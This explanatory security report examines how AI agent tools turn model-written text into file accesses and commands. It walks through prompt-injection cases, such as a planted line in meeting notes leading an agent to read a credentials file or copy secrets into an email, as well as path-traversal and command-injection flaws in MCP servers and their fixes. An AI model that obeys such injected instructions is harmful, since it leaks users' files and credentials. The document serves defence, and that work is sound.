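# Input sanitisation and validation against local file inclusion and remote code execution in AI agent tool chains

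## How text becomes a file access or a running program

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. The tools are ordinary software that can read a file, query a database or run a command on the machine. This lets people instruct a computer in plain language, but it also means that text, some of it from strangers, is turned into file names and commands.

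In local file inclusion (LFI), an attacker makes a program read or load a local file that the attacker should not be able to reach. In remote code execution (RCE), a remote attacker makes a machine run code of their choice. Programmers have long defended against both with validation, which rejects inputs that fail a rule, and sanitisation, which removes or escapes parts of an input to make it safe for the program that receives it. It is less clear how well these defences work when a language model writes the inputs.

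### One request, step by step

Suppose an assistant summarises files in a project folder, and a user asks it to summarise Monday's meeting notes. Its file-reading tool comes from a separate program called a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools.

The application that hosts the model first requests a list of tools from the server. According to the standard's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry in the list has a name, a prose description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments. The file reader's schema might have one required argument, a string containing a path. The application adds these entries, but never the code behind the tools, to the model's input alongside the user's request.

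The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments:

```json
{ "name": "read_file", "arguments": { "path": "notes/monday.txt" } }
```

Nothing has accessed the disk yet. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application parses the text and forwards the call to the server. There, a handler, the function that implements the tool, adds the string to the project folder's path and calls the operating system to open the file. The server returns the contents, the application adds them to the model's input, and the model either writes its summary or makes another call.

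Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that developers already use to let Claude keep notes between conversations. The model issues commands to view, create or delete files under a folder named `/memories`, and the developer's handler maps that name to real storage. The model can write any path into a command, so Anthropic makes the handler responsible for rejecting paths that lead outside the folder.

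### What goes wrong at the sink

Opening the file is a sink, an operation that does harm if it receives hostile input. If the handler opens any path it receives, it will return a private key when given the path to one. In a path traversal attack, the attacker supplies a path that leads outside the permitted folder.

The term local file inclusion comes from web programming, especially PHP sites. A page's URL would contain a template's name, which the script would pass to PHP's `include` statement. A visitor who changed the name could make the server load another local file. Because `include` also executes any PHP code in the file it loads, the visitor might be able to run code as well as read files. Agent tools mostly open files without executing them, and this report uses the term more broadly to mean any unauthorised file access through a tool.

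Remote code execution can happen in several ways. A tool may insert an argument into a shell command, and the shell may then run part of the argument as an extra command (command injection). A tool may also pass an argument to a permitted program that interprets it as an option flag (argument injection), or it may run code that the model has written. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path, unescaped, into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. The tool's description gave no sign that the path would become part of a command, and checking the argument only as a path would have been inadequate.

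Security analysts trace such flows using taint, a mark that stays with data from an untrusted source as it moves through a program. A taint-style flaw exists when marked data reaches a sink without passing a check or conversion suited to that sink. Sun and colleagues mark every argument of every tool except those whose whole purpose is to run commands, since running a command is expected behaviour there. This exclusion is sensible for counting bugs, but it leaves out the risk from general shell tools. Such a tool has hardly any invalid inputs, so an attacker who can steer the model doesn't need a bug in the tool.

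### Why an honest user is not enough

An honest user can still end up with a harmful tool call, because the user's request is only part of what the model reads. The rest includes tool descriptions, web pages, emails and the contents of files. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a prompt injection as untrusted text that enters an AI system and is meant to override its instructions. Suppose a contractor has added a line to Monday's notes telling the assistant to read a credentials file elsewhere on the disk and include the contents in its summary. The model may then write a well-formed call to read that file, even though the user never asked for it.

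The weakness arises because language models process their input as one long text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's software site, states that there is "no rigorous way to separate instructions from data" within it. An application can label the notes as information only, and the model will often treat them that way, but nothing guarantees it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a variant that is harder to detect. A user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a colleague, and a line planted in a log file leads the agent to copy secret settings into the report. The task required both reading files and sending an email, so the list of tools called would look normal.

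An attack can also work without the model following injected instructions. In their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish such instructions from malicious data, which contains no instructions and causes harm when a sensitive operation uses it. For example, a model could copy a malicious file name from a folder listing into its next tool call just because it appears there. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) show that text the model repeats at someone's request can also run as a tool call, because the software between the model and its tools recognises calls by their format. They reproduced this in six agent frameworks and concluded that tools must treat arguments written by a model as untrusted at the moment of execution.

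A more resistant model lowers the odds of a successful attack but does not remove the unsafe sink. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested seven language models against five attack scenarios in a test application with a flaw that let an attacker send network requests from the server. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others, but the flaw was in the application, and the model only carried the attacker's influence to it.

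### Three places for a check

A defender can check text before the model reads it, check the tool call after the model writes it, or check the argument inside the tool just before the sink. The MCP specification has rules for all three. Applications that connect to MCP servers should validate tool results before the model gets them, and should show a call's inputs to the user before sending it. Servers must validate all tool inputs. However, the protocol does not enforce these rules. Sun and colleagues note that it standardises the format of a call but does not enforce privilege boundaries.

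Filtering the incoming text means searching the meeting notes for anything that resembles an order to the assistant. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), cleaning inputs and filtering tool responses are the most widely deployed defences. Both depend on wording, which an attacker can choose. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that filters reduce obvious injections but fail against text that looks benign. A plain file name contains almost nothing that such a filter could detect.

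A check on the tool call has something more concrete to examine, and it can compare the call with the user's task. In *DRIFT* (2025), a planner writes down which functions the task should need and what their parameters should look like before the agent starts work, and a validator then compares each call with the plan. *DRIFT* also masks instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, also want systems to authorise each action separately at the tool call, where many now rely on a broad credential granted at the start. A person can check calls too, and the MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse one. The drawback of checking at this point is that code outside the tool has to predict how the tool will interpret a value. A path can have several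 spellings, and a harmless-looking name can be a link to a file somewhere else.

Anthropic advises developers using its memory tool to resolve each path to its canonical form, the standard way of writing the location it leads to, and verify that it is within the permitted folder. This check does not need to detect a prompt injection, because it rejects any path outside the folder, whether the path came from an attacker, a model error or the user. However, the tool's handler usually lacks the reason for the call. If the permitted project folder also holds a salary spreadsheet, a request for the spreadsheet passes even when a line in the meeting notes prompted it.

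### A string is not a safe path

Many agents already run a schema check on every call, which compares only the form of the call with the tool's declared arguments. *Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for refining tool calls, lists what its validator enforces: required fields are present, undeclared fields are absent, each value has the right type, numbers fall within bounds, and strings meet any limits on length, pattern or permitted values. In the running example, the schema requires only a string, so the path to the credentials file passes the check.

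Model providers can enforce the schema while the model writes the call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's output, piece by piece, to text that fits the schema, so a booking tool that needs the number 2 never receives the word "two". Anthropic says this means developers no longer need to validate and retry tool calls. That is true for types, but developers still need to check that the values are safe in order to protect the files on disk.

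Richer schemas narrow the gap somewhat. The July 2026 revision of the protocol allows tool schemas to use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A schema that lists five permitted file names is an allowlist, so the tool refuses everything else. But a fixed list cannot work for an assistant whose folder changes every day, and checking a path's spelling cannot determine where it leads, because that depends on the state of the disk when the tool opens the file.

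Ananto and colleagues used tools' own descriptions to check whether calls that are valid in form are also safe. Two string arguments may need different tests if one is a database query and the other a web address. If a tool is described as limited to workspace files but opens a file elsewhere, it violates its description, even if it returns normally and breaks no schema rule. Among 3,405 tools on 273 MCP servers, the researchers verified bugs in 343 tools (about 10%) across 118 servers (about 43%). These results show that a valid call is weak evidence of safety, but they are not rates of LFI and RCE, because some of the bugs don't involve files or commands.

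### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim under test is that strict sanitisation and validation block most LFI and RCE attacks on agent tool chains. Practical guidance is broadly consistent with this claim. *Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization*, a control from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for validation at each step of a complex workflow and for sanitising one tool's output before another tool uses it. The control includes these steps because passing data through many tools, people and agents gives an attacker more places to enter and leaves each check with less information about where a value came from.

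In the claim, "most" could refer to known flaws, to attempts in an experiment or to attacks in the world, and these shares may differ. "Strict" is a bigger problem, because if a check counts as strict only when it stops attacks, the claim is true by definition. A fair test uses a rule that someone could write down beforehand, such as resolving the path and then comparing it with the folder, and measures how many attacks get past the rule and how often developers implement it correctly.

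Theory can show that a check holds for every possible input, given assumptions about the program that receives the input. Case reports offer some early evidence of how often real tools meet those assumptions. One of them concerns the memory tool described above. NVD's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit checked whether a path began with the name of the permitted folder, but not whether the name ended there. A model under prompt injection could therefore read and write in a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. The case is evidence that checks need to be exact, though a single report can't show how common such flaws are.

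*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 entries from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and kept 24 as genuine MCP flaws, most of them command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. This suggests that better input handling would address a large share of reported flaws. But researchers report what they know how to look for, and these counts don't measure how many attacks better input handling would stop.

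Automated tests can find flaws before anyone reports them. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP server code and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each by getting an agent to trigger it from a natural-language prompt. This count is not directly comparable with the 118 servers out of 273 in *ToFu*, because Sun and colleagues required a complete attack through an agent and looked for only three classes of flaw, while Ananto and colleagues tested a wider range of properties in *ToFu* and treated any argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests workflows in which several tools handle the data in turn. A confirmed flaw in any of these studies is solid evidence that a check is missing or broken, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the checks work, since the tester may not have tried the right input.

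Attributing a drop in successful attacks to a particular defence requires a controlled experiment that runs the same attacks with and without it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) added safety constraints to tool descriptions and had the model reconsider unsafe calls, and the attack success rate fell to 0.04% of trials. This figure applies only to the attacks tested. The defence also relies on the model's judgement and leaves the server's code unchanged, so the result is poor evidence about validation inside the tool.

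Tests of systems in use come closest to the conditions the claim is about, because the attacker faces the whole product with all its checks in place. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) reports on two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) against proprietary agent products in 2025. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents, and it was unclear whether products built under stricter coding standards and formal review had the same weaknesses. Two tests are too few to give a success rate, but they can show whether those weaknesses remain after professional review.

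## What theory says validation can guarantee

Proving that a check works requires an exact definition of an attack. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition for web applications that build database queries from user input. The definition also applies to tools that build commands from a model's arguments.

### Injection as a change of structure

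A database first parses each query, grouping its words into a tree according to a grammar. Su and Wassermann observed that an ordinary input fills one place in that tree, while an attack changes the tree around that place.

Suppose a notes tool searches a database in a made-up query language. The developer wrote a query that should only ever return Ana's notes, and the model supplies the year, shown here in brackets:

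```text
owner is ana and year is [2026]
```

Now suppose the argument is `2026 or year is 2025`. The tool pastes it into the query, and the database groups "and" before "or", as most languages do. The two trees look like this:

```text
BEFORE                      AFTER

and                         or
├── owner is ana            ├── and
└── year is [2026]          │   ├── owner is ana
                            │   └── year is [2026
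                            └── year is 2025]
```

In the first tree, one node holds the whole input and nothing else. In the second, the input spreads over two branches, and the only node containing all of it is the root, which also contains the developer's words. The database now returns everyone's notes from 2025. The input has no quotation marks or odd symbols, so a filter that looks for those would let it through.

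In the formal version, an application joins fixed strings and filtered inputs into a query. The developer chooses a set *U* of grammar symbols that an input may stand for, such as numbers and names. An input is a valid syntactic form if some node in the query's parse tree has a label from *U* and has exactly that input as its leaves. The query is an attack if it parses and at least one of its inputs is not a valid syntactic form.

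Su and Wassermann implemented this as a check called SQLCheck. It puts markers around each input and parses the query with an extended grammar, in which a marked stretch of text can appear only where a single symbol from *U* could. They proved that the check passes exactly those queries that are grammatical and are not attacks under their definition. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. The attacks came from a list compiled by other researchers, so they were not designed to defeat SQLCheck. Su and Wassermann also concede that an attacker who guessed the markers could get past their implementation.

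*Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) showed that the definition can miss attacks and reject harmless queries. An input that is a complete function call fills one node, so it can pass even though it makes the database run something. If a tool joins a file name and an extension inside one quoted string, neither input fills a node, so the check refuses a harmless query. A developer can exclude function calls from *U*, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that developers would know exactly which symbols to exclude. They propose a definition based on what the injected text does. Text is harmless if all of it lies within a closed value, meaning finished data such as a number or a quoted string, with nothing left to compute or look up. Any injected text outside a closed value is code. Under this definition, the notes query is still an attack, because "or" is code, and the file name passes.

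They also proved, for a simplified version of SQL, that any application that always copies some input into its query unchecked is open to injection, however carefully the developer chooses the surrounding text.

### Why parameterisation works

With parameterisation, the tool sends the query and the input separately. The database parses `owner is ana and year is ?` into a complete tree before the input arrives, then puts the input in the leaf marked by the question mark. Given the hostile argument above, the database looks for notes whose year equals the entire string `2026 or year is 2025`, and finds none. No input can change the tree, because the parser never receives the input. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that parameterised queries properly mitigate SQL injection and that websites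 now rarely suffer from it.

The guarantee is narrow, though. Database placeholders generally stand only for values, so a tool that lets the model pick a table or column needs an allowlist of names. The guarantee also covers only one parser. Passing a value to another program as a separate argument keeps it away from the shell but doesn't rule out argument injection. A database may also store a hostile value safely until a second tool retrieves it and pastes it into a new command. This second-order attack matters for tool chains because it can work even when the first tool handles the value correctly.

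### When two parsers disagree

Tools can't parameterise everything, and they have to read structured text such as JSON, the format of most tool calls. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues offer a more general approach, which they call language-theoretic security. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language with its own grammar, like a small programming language. The code that receives inputs should accept those in the language and reject all others, and the language should be as simple as the job allows.

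Simplicity matters because more complex input languages need more powerful checkers. A regular expression, the pattern-matching notation that many filters use, can describe a date or a fixed-length record but not arbitrarily deep nesting, such as brackets within brackets, which requires a parser with a stack. Regular expressions are therefore too weak to filter SQL reliably. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small subset of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for it.

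They also call validation of full SQL hopeless because modern SQL can express any computation, but this is too pessimistic about syntax. Databases parse every query they run, and Su and Wassermann's check takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the query's length. However, nobody can predict in general how a query in such a powerful language will behave.

They also argue that a checker's approval is useful only if the program that uses the input reads it the same way. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language when the languages are simple, but no general algorithm exists for more complex ones, so developers can't rely on testing to establish that two parsers agree. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a longer report from the same group, formalises the parse tree differential attack, in which an attacker looks for inputs that two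 programs parse differently.

Sassaman and colleagues give an example from the certificates that identify websites. When a certificate contained several names, one widely used library returned only the first, Internet Explorer also accepted some of the later ones, and Firefox could be made to accept any name. Someone who controlled one site could get a certificate past a check on the first name and then pose as a bank. The flaw appeared only when the programs worked together, although each program's reading was consistent enough by itself.

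Parsers can also disagree about tool calls. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) compared the parsers that handle a call on its way from the model to the tool. Of 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 read at least one test input differently. Most of the pattern came from two design choices: which value a parser keeps when an argument appears twice, and whether it treats slightly different argument names as the same. If a call contains two different paths and the checker keeps one while the tool keeps the other, the tool opens a file that the checker didn't check. The test inputs were built to expose such differences, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary calls go wrong. Still, a developer who puts a separate checker in front of a tool shouldn't assume that both read the call the same way.

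One repair is to parse the call once and pass the parsed value, rather than the original text, to both the checker and the tool. Where several programs must each parse the text, they can reject anything ambiguous. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, for example, rejects repeated names, numbers too large for some programs to represent exactly, and web addresses that lead to different hosts under two standard readings. This goes against Postel's law, an old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such tolerance helps different systems work together but makes their parsers less consistent, and so less secure.

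### From fixed choices to whole programs

These results suggest a ranking of tool inputs by how much a check can guarantee.

| Input | What a check can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A value from a fixed set | The developer approved this value | A bad choice among approved values |
| A path under one folder | The file is in the folder, if the check and the file opening resolve the path identically | Files in the folder that have nothing to do with the task |
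| An argument to a fixed program | The argument arrives as one piece of data and no shell parses it | How the program itself interprets the argument |
| A free shell string | The command fits a small grammar chosen by the developer | What the permitted programs can do, and any mismatch between that grammar and the shell's |
| A whole program | The code stays within a restricted language | What code in an unrestricted language will do |

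In the first three rows, the developer writes the structure and the model fills in a value. In the last two, the model writes the structure as well, and the definitions of injection are little use. Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, practically every call to a general shell tool is an injection. They accept this, noting that some software exists precisely to run its users' code. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, whether a call is an attack depends entirely on *U*. If *U* includes whole commands, no call is an attack, and if it includes only values, nearly every call is. So a defender has to ask what the code will do when it runs.

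Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well any check can answer that question for whole programs. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever read the credentials file. For any calculation that doesn't touch files, someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then reads the credentials file. That program reads the file only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all of them. Ray and Ligatti use much the same construction to show that no analysis of an application's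 source code can detect injection exactly.

Checking code is still useful, because a checker can be right every time it approves a program, provided that it may also refuse safe ones. A checker that accepts only arithmetic, with no loops or file access, is easy to write and its approvals are reliable, but it would refuse most of the scripts that make a coding agent useful. According to Ray and Ligatti, a source-code analysis that never misses an injection must likewise reject every application that always copies some input straight into its query, which a lot of ordinary software does.

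The theorem also doesn't rule out controls that act while the program runs. A sandbox can block a program's attempt to read the credentials file without having to predict it. Similarly, Ray and Ligatti show that software can precisely detect injection at run time by tracking which characters came from untrusted sources, although they cite earlier systems whose fine-grained tracking slowed programs by thousands of percent.

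### Why the guarantees stop at the prompt

Keeping the developer's instructions fixed and putting data such as meeting notes in a placeholder does not protect a prompt the way parameterisation protects a SQL query, because a placeholder depends on the grammar of the program that reads it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

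Format checks don't solve this either, because a valid input can still carry an attacker's instructions (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026). For example, a calendar entry can have a correct date and time, and a title containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's email.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem can't be fixed inside the model. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The question is how well anyone could tell from those numbers where the text came from. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

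*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce them with identical frequencies, which makes the best guess a coin toss, and 1 if they never overlap. The word "write" starts out as the same numbers in the user's request and in the contractor's note, so there is some overlap and the error can't be zero.

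The argument is weaker for the later stages of the model, where the numbers also reflect context, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. Their conclusion is also about guarantees and doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. A model could resist nearly every injection and still fall under the theorem. The exception they make matters most for tools. The theorem doesn't apply if a separate program outside the model, such as a check at the sink, decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

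A system can also limit what reaches the model that chooses its actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent in two. One model reads the untrusted text but can't choose actions, and it may pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that can. None of these has room for an instruction. In the paper's shopping agent, for instance, each product review is reduced to two scores, for its relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three case studies, which also included a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. The paper doesn't address misleading data, however, so a fake review can still earn a high score. The method is also much less suited to tasks that need the words themselves, such as summarising meeting notes.

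### The confused deputy

Even a check that reads every input correctly can approve a request that the user had no right to make. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

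The file name was valid, and Hardy explains why no sensible check on it would have helped. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories. Banning the compiler's own directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. In his view, the real fault was that the compiler held permissions from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use.

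Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give access they already had. The compiler would use its own separate capability for the statistics file, so nobody would need to inspect file names.

An agent is in a similar position to the compiler. When it reads the contractor's line in Monday's notes and then opens the salary spreadsheet, it uses the user's permission to do what the contractor wants. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe the model as a confused deputy in some applications with tools. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a developer can repair an ordinary deputy but can't reliably stop a model from mixing up whose instructions it is following.

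Capabilities can still help, but only if something other than the model grants them. If the user attaches Monday's notes to the request and the application grants access to that one file, nothing in the notes can get the model to open the spreadsheet. If the model may ask for any file in the folder, the notes could again lead it to open the spreadsheet. David C also relays a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant that had read the contractor's notes could open only what the contractor could open. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the notes with the user's private budget, even if the user had asked it to.

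## Reported flaws in file-path checks and their repairs

An agent's file tools usually get access to a whole folder rather than a separate capability for each file, so they must check that every path the model writes stays inside that folder. The check takes only a few lines of code, but developers keep getting it wrong, including those at Anthropic, which created MCP.

### A path check, step by step

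Suppose a tool may read anything under `/srv/data` and nothing else, and the model asks for `reports/june%20draft.txt`. Here `reports` is a symbolic link, an entry on the disk that redirects to another location, and it leads to `/srv/data/2026/reports`. A correct check on this harmless request has five steps:

```text
1. Decode    reports/june draft.txt
2. Join      /srv/data/reports/june draft.txt
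3. Resolve   /srv/data/2026/reports/june draft.txt
4. Compare   "srv" matches, "data" matches: the file is inside
5. Open      the same file that steps 3 and 4 examined
```

Decoding turns codes such as `%20`, which stands for a space in web addresses, back into ordinary characters. Only tools that accept encoded paths need this step, but they must decode a path before checking it. Otherwise an encoded slash can pass the check as part of a file name and become a real slash afterwards.

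Putting the permitted folder in front of the path offers little protection by itself. In Python, joining `/srv/data` to a path that starts with a slash discards `/srv/data`, so the tool uses the model's path unchanged.

Resolving a path means finding its real location by following links and applying relative parts such as `..`, the parent folder. The tool should leave both jobs to the operating system, because their order matters. If `/srv/data/reports` links to a folder on another disk, then on Unix systems `/srv/data/reports/..` is the parent of that other folder, not `/srv/data`. Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, that Windows handles `..` differently and opens `b` when given `a/../b` even if `a` doesn't exist.

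The tool then compares the result with the permitted folder, one folder name at a time. If it only checked whether the text of one path began with the other, it would wrongly accept `/srv/data-archived` when the permitted folder is `/srv/data`. The tool should also resolve the permitted folder, in case that is a link.

The table shows what can go wrong when a tool has every step but one.

| Missing step | Path the tool approves | What it opens |
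|---|---|---|
| Applying relative parts | `/srv/data/../payroll/june.csv` | A file in `/srv/payroll` |
| Following links | `/srv/data/shared/june.csv`, where `shared` links to `/srv/payroll` | A file in `/srv/payroll` |
| Comparing whole folder names | `/srv/data-archived/june.csv` | A file in a sibling folder |
| Opening the file that it checked | `/srv/data/june.csv`, an ordinary file during the check, which someone then replaces with a link | Whatever the new link leads to |

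A file that doesn't exist yet has no location to resolve, so the tool should resolve and check its parent folder, then create the file there.

The swapped file in the last row is the hardest problem to fix. Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The tool's check is correct when it runs, but the files on disk change before the tool opens the one it checked. Neil describes a variant in which someone moves a folder while the operating system is resolving the path.

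An attacker can win such a race only by changing files on the machine. Neil accepts that checking the path can be enough when attackers can't change files, but warns that they may be able to do so indirectly, for example when a program unpacks an archive containing links. Agents make this indirect access more likely, because a shell tool, a build script and a second agent may all be writing to the folder that the file tool reads. Viridis Security's *Security Report* (2026) describes such a race in an MCP server with file tools and rates it high severity, because an attacker who won it could read or write any file.

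### Confining the opening itself

The best repair for the race is to have the operating system check the path while it opens the file. Since Linux 5.6, programs have been able to request this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through the `openat2` system call. According to the Linux man-pages project's *openat2(2)* (2026), the call is mainly meant to let trusted programs restrict how the system resolves untrusted paths.

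The program first opens the permitted folder and keeps a handle to it, which continues to refer to that folder even if someone renames it. It then gives the kernel the handle, the model's path and the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option. The kernel follows the path part by part and refuses to open the file if any part leads out of the folder. Because the kernel checks the path while opening the file, the path can't change what it refers to between the check and the open. If something moves during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside the folder, the call fails and the program can try again.

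`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the permitted folder as the top of the disk, so a link to an absolute path stays inside it. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses all links, which is simpler but can break ordinary work, because many people use links to organise their files. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has an equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. According to the Linux manual, FreeBSD's earlier attempt had a bug that made it effectively insecure.

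Since version 1.24, released in 2025, Go has included a type called `os.Root` that opens files only within a chosen folder, so developers don't have to make these calls themselves. Neil suggests, as a rule of thumb, that code joining a fixed folder to an externally supplied filename should probably use `os.Root` instead.

`os.Root` doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount point, where an administrator has attached another part of the disk inside the folder, although the Linux call has a separate option for that. Neither detects a hard link to a file that is also stored outside the folder, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and that name is inside the folder.

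Neil notes that the file functions of Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript, lack the calls that `os.Root` relies on, so `os.Root` remains open to races when Go runs there. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server also runs on Node.js, and such a server can resolve and compare every path correctly and still be vulnerable to races. Its operator can limit the damage by running it in a sandbox or under an account with no access to anything outside the folder.

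### Two flaws in the Filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem server, published as a reference implementation for other developers to follow, lets an agent read, write and list files in folders that the user names at start-up. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to get outside those folders, both found on 30 March 2025.

One of them, CVE-2025-53110, was the prefix mistake. The code treated a path as inside a permitted folder if its text began with that folder's name, so it also accepted sibling folders whose names began the same way. Another researcher found the same flaw independently and reported it on 1 June. That account, Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, gives the example of a user who shares `/mnt/finance/data` with Claude and unknowingly shares `/mnt/finance/data-archived` too. An ordinary request could lead the model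 into the archive, even without an attacker.

CVE-2025-53109 is more instructive, because the server did have a check for links and the check worked. The fault was in what happened next. In simplified form, the code did this:

```text
try:
    find the real location of the path
    if it is outside the permitted folders, raise an error
    otherwise return the real location
if any error occurs:
    check the parent folder of the original path
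    if that is permitted, return the original path
```

The developers wrote the error branch for new files, whose real location the system can't find, but it caught every error. When a link pointed outside the permitted folders, the link check raised an error. The branch caught it and then checked the folder that contained the link. That folder was permitted, so the server approved the path.

Beber used the flaw to read and write files anywhere the server's account could reach. Such write access can let an attacker run code, because operating systems run certain files automatically. Beber demonstrated this on a single computer by making a calculator open at the next login. The attack requires someone to place a link where the server will accept it. In the demonstration, a user with few privileges created the link, and an agent working for a more privileged user followed it. An outsider attacking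 a single-user laptop would need another way to plant the link, such as a synchronised folder.

Anthropic released version 2025.7.1 on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) both list it as the fix. Code with the same faults should compare whole folder names and use the new-file branch only when the system reports that the file doesn't exist. On any other error, it should refuse the request.

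Beber also recorded that Claude, after listing a folder outside its limits, checked which folders it was allowed to use and flagged the mismatch as a possible security vulnerability. By then, the server had already returned the listing.

Both mistakes have appeared elsewhere. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31848 · Anthropic · Filesystem Mcp Server+1* (2025) reports the prefix mistake in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a month after the Filesystem fix. The flaw in Anthropic's memory tool, catalogued in 2026, was the same mistake. Anthropic made it in three products, which suggests that a shared, well-tested function would be safer than a new check in each tool.

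NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail* describes a file server that checked the path before resolving symbolic links, so it approved one location and opened another. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) describes a similar flaw in fast-filesystem-mcp, a server that didn't resolve links to their real locations.

A correct check can also fail if it is applied in too few places. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, tested a server that blocked reading a file through a link pointing outside the permitted folder. Its search tool still returned the file's contents because it checked only the starting folder, not the entries it found during the search. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, reports that Anthropic's Filesystem server now resolves and checks every entry during a search.

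### A limit that the git server didn't enforce

Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets an agent work with Git, a program that records versions of a project's files in that project's repository. A user can start the server with an option that names the one repository the agent may use. The model also writes a repository path in every later tool call.

Anthropic's Git MCP server was safe only if the model always wrote the repository path the user had chosen. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, a report by the security company Cyata, shows that the code took the path from each call and never compared it with the one set at start-up. An attacker who could influence the model could therefore direct it to any other repository the server could reach. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-68145.

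The repair uses the check described above. According to the official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the server now resolves the configured repository and the requested path, following links, and verifies that the path is inside the repository before running any Git operation.

Cyata reported the problem on 24 June 2025. A day later the report was marked "informative", meaning that no fix was needed. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July with more serious findings, including argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report. The Hacker News (2026) brought the flaws to wider attention in January. The initial response is understandable given only the missing comparison, which let an agent read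 the wrong repository, but it looked worse once Cyata showed what other tools could do with the same access.

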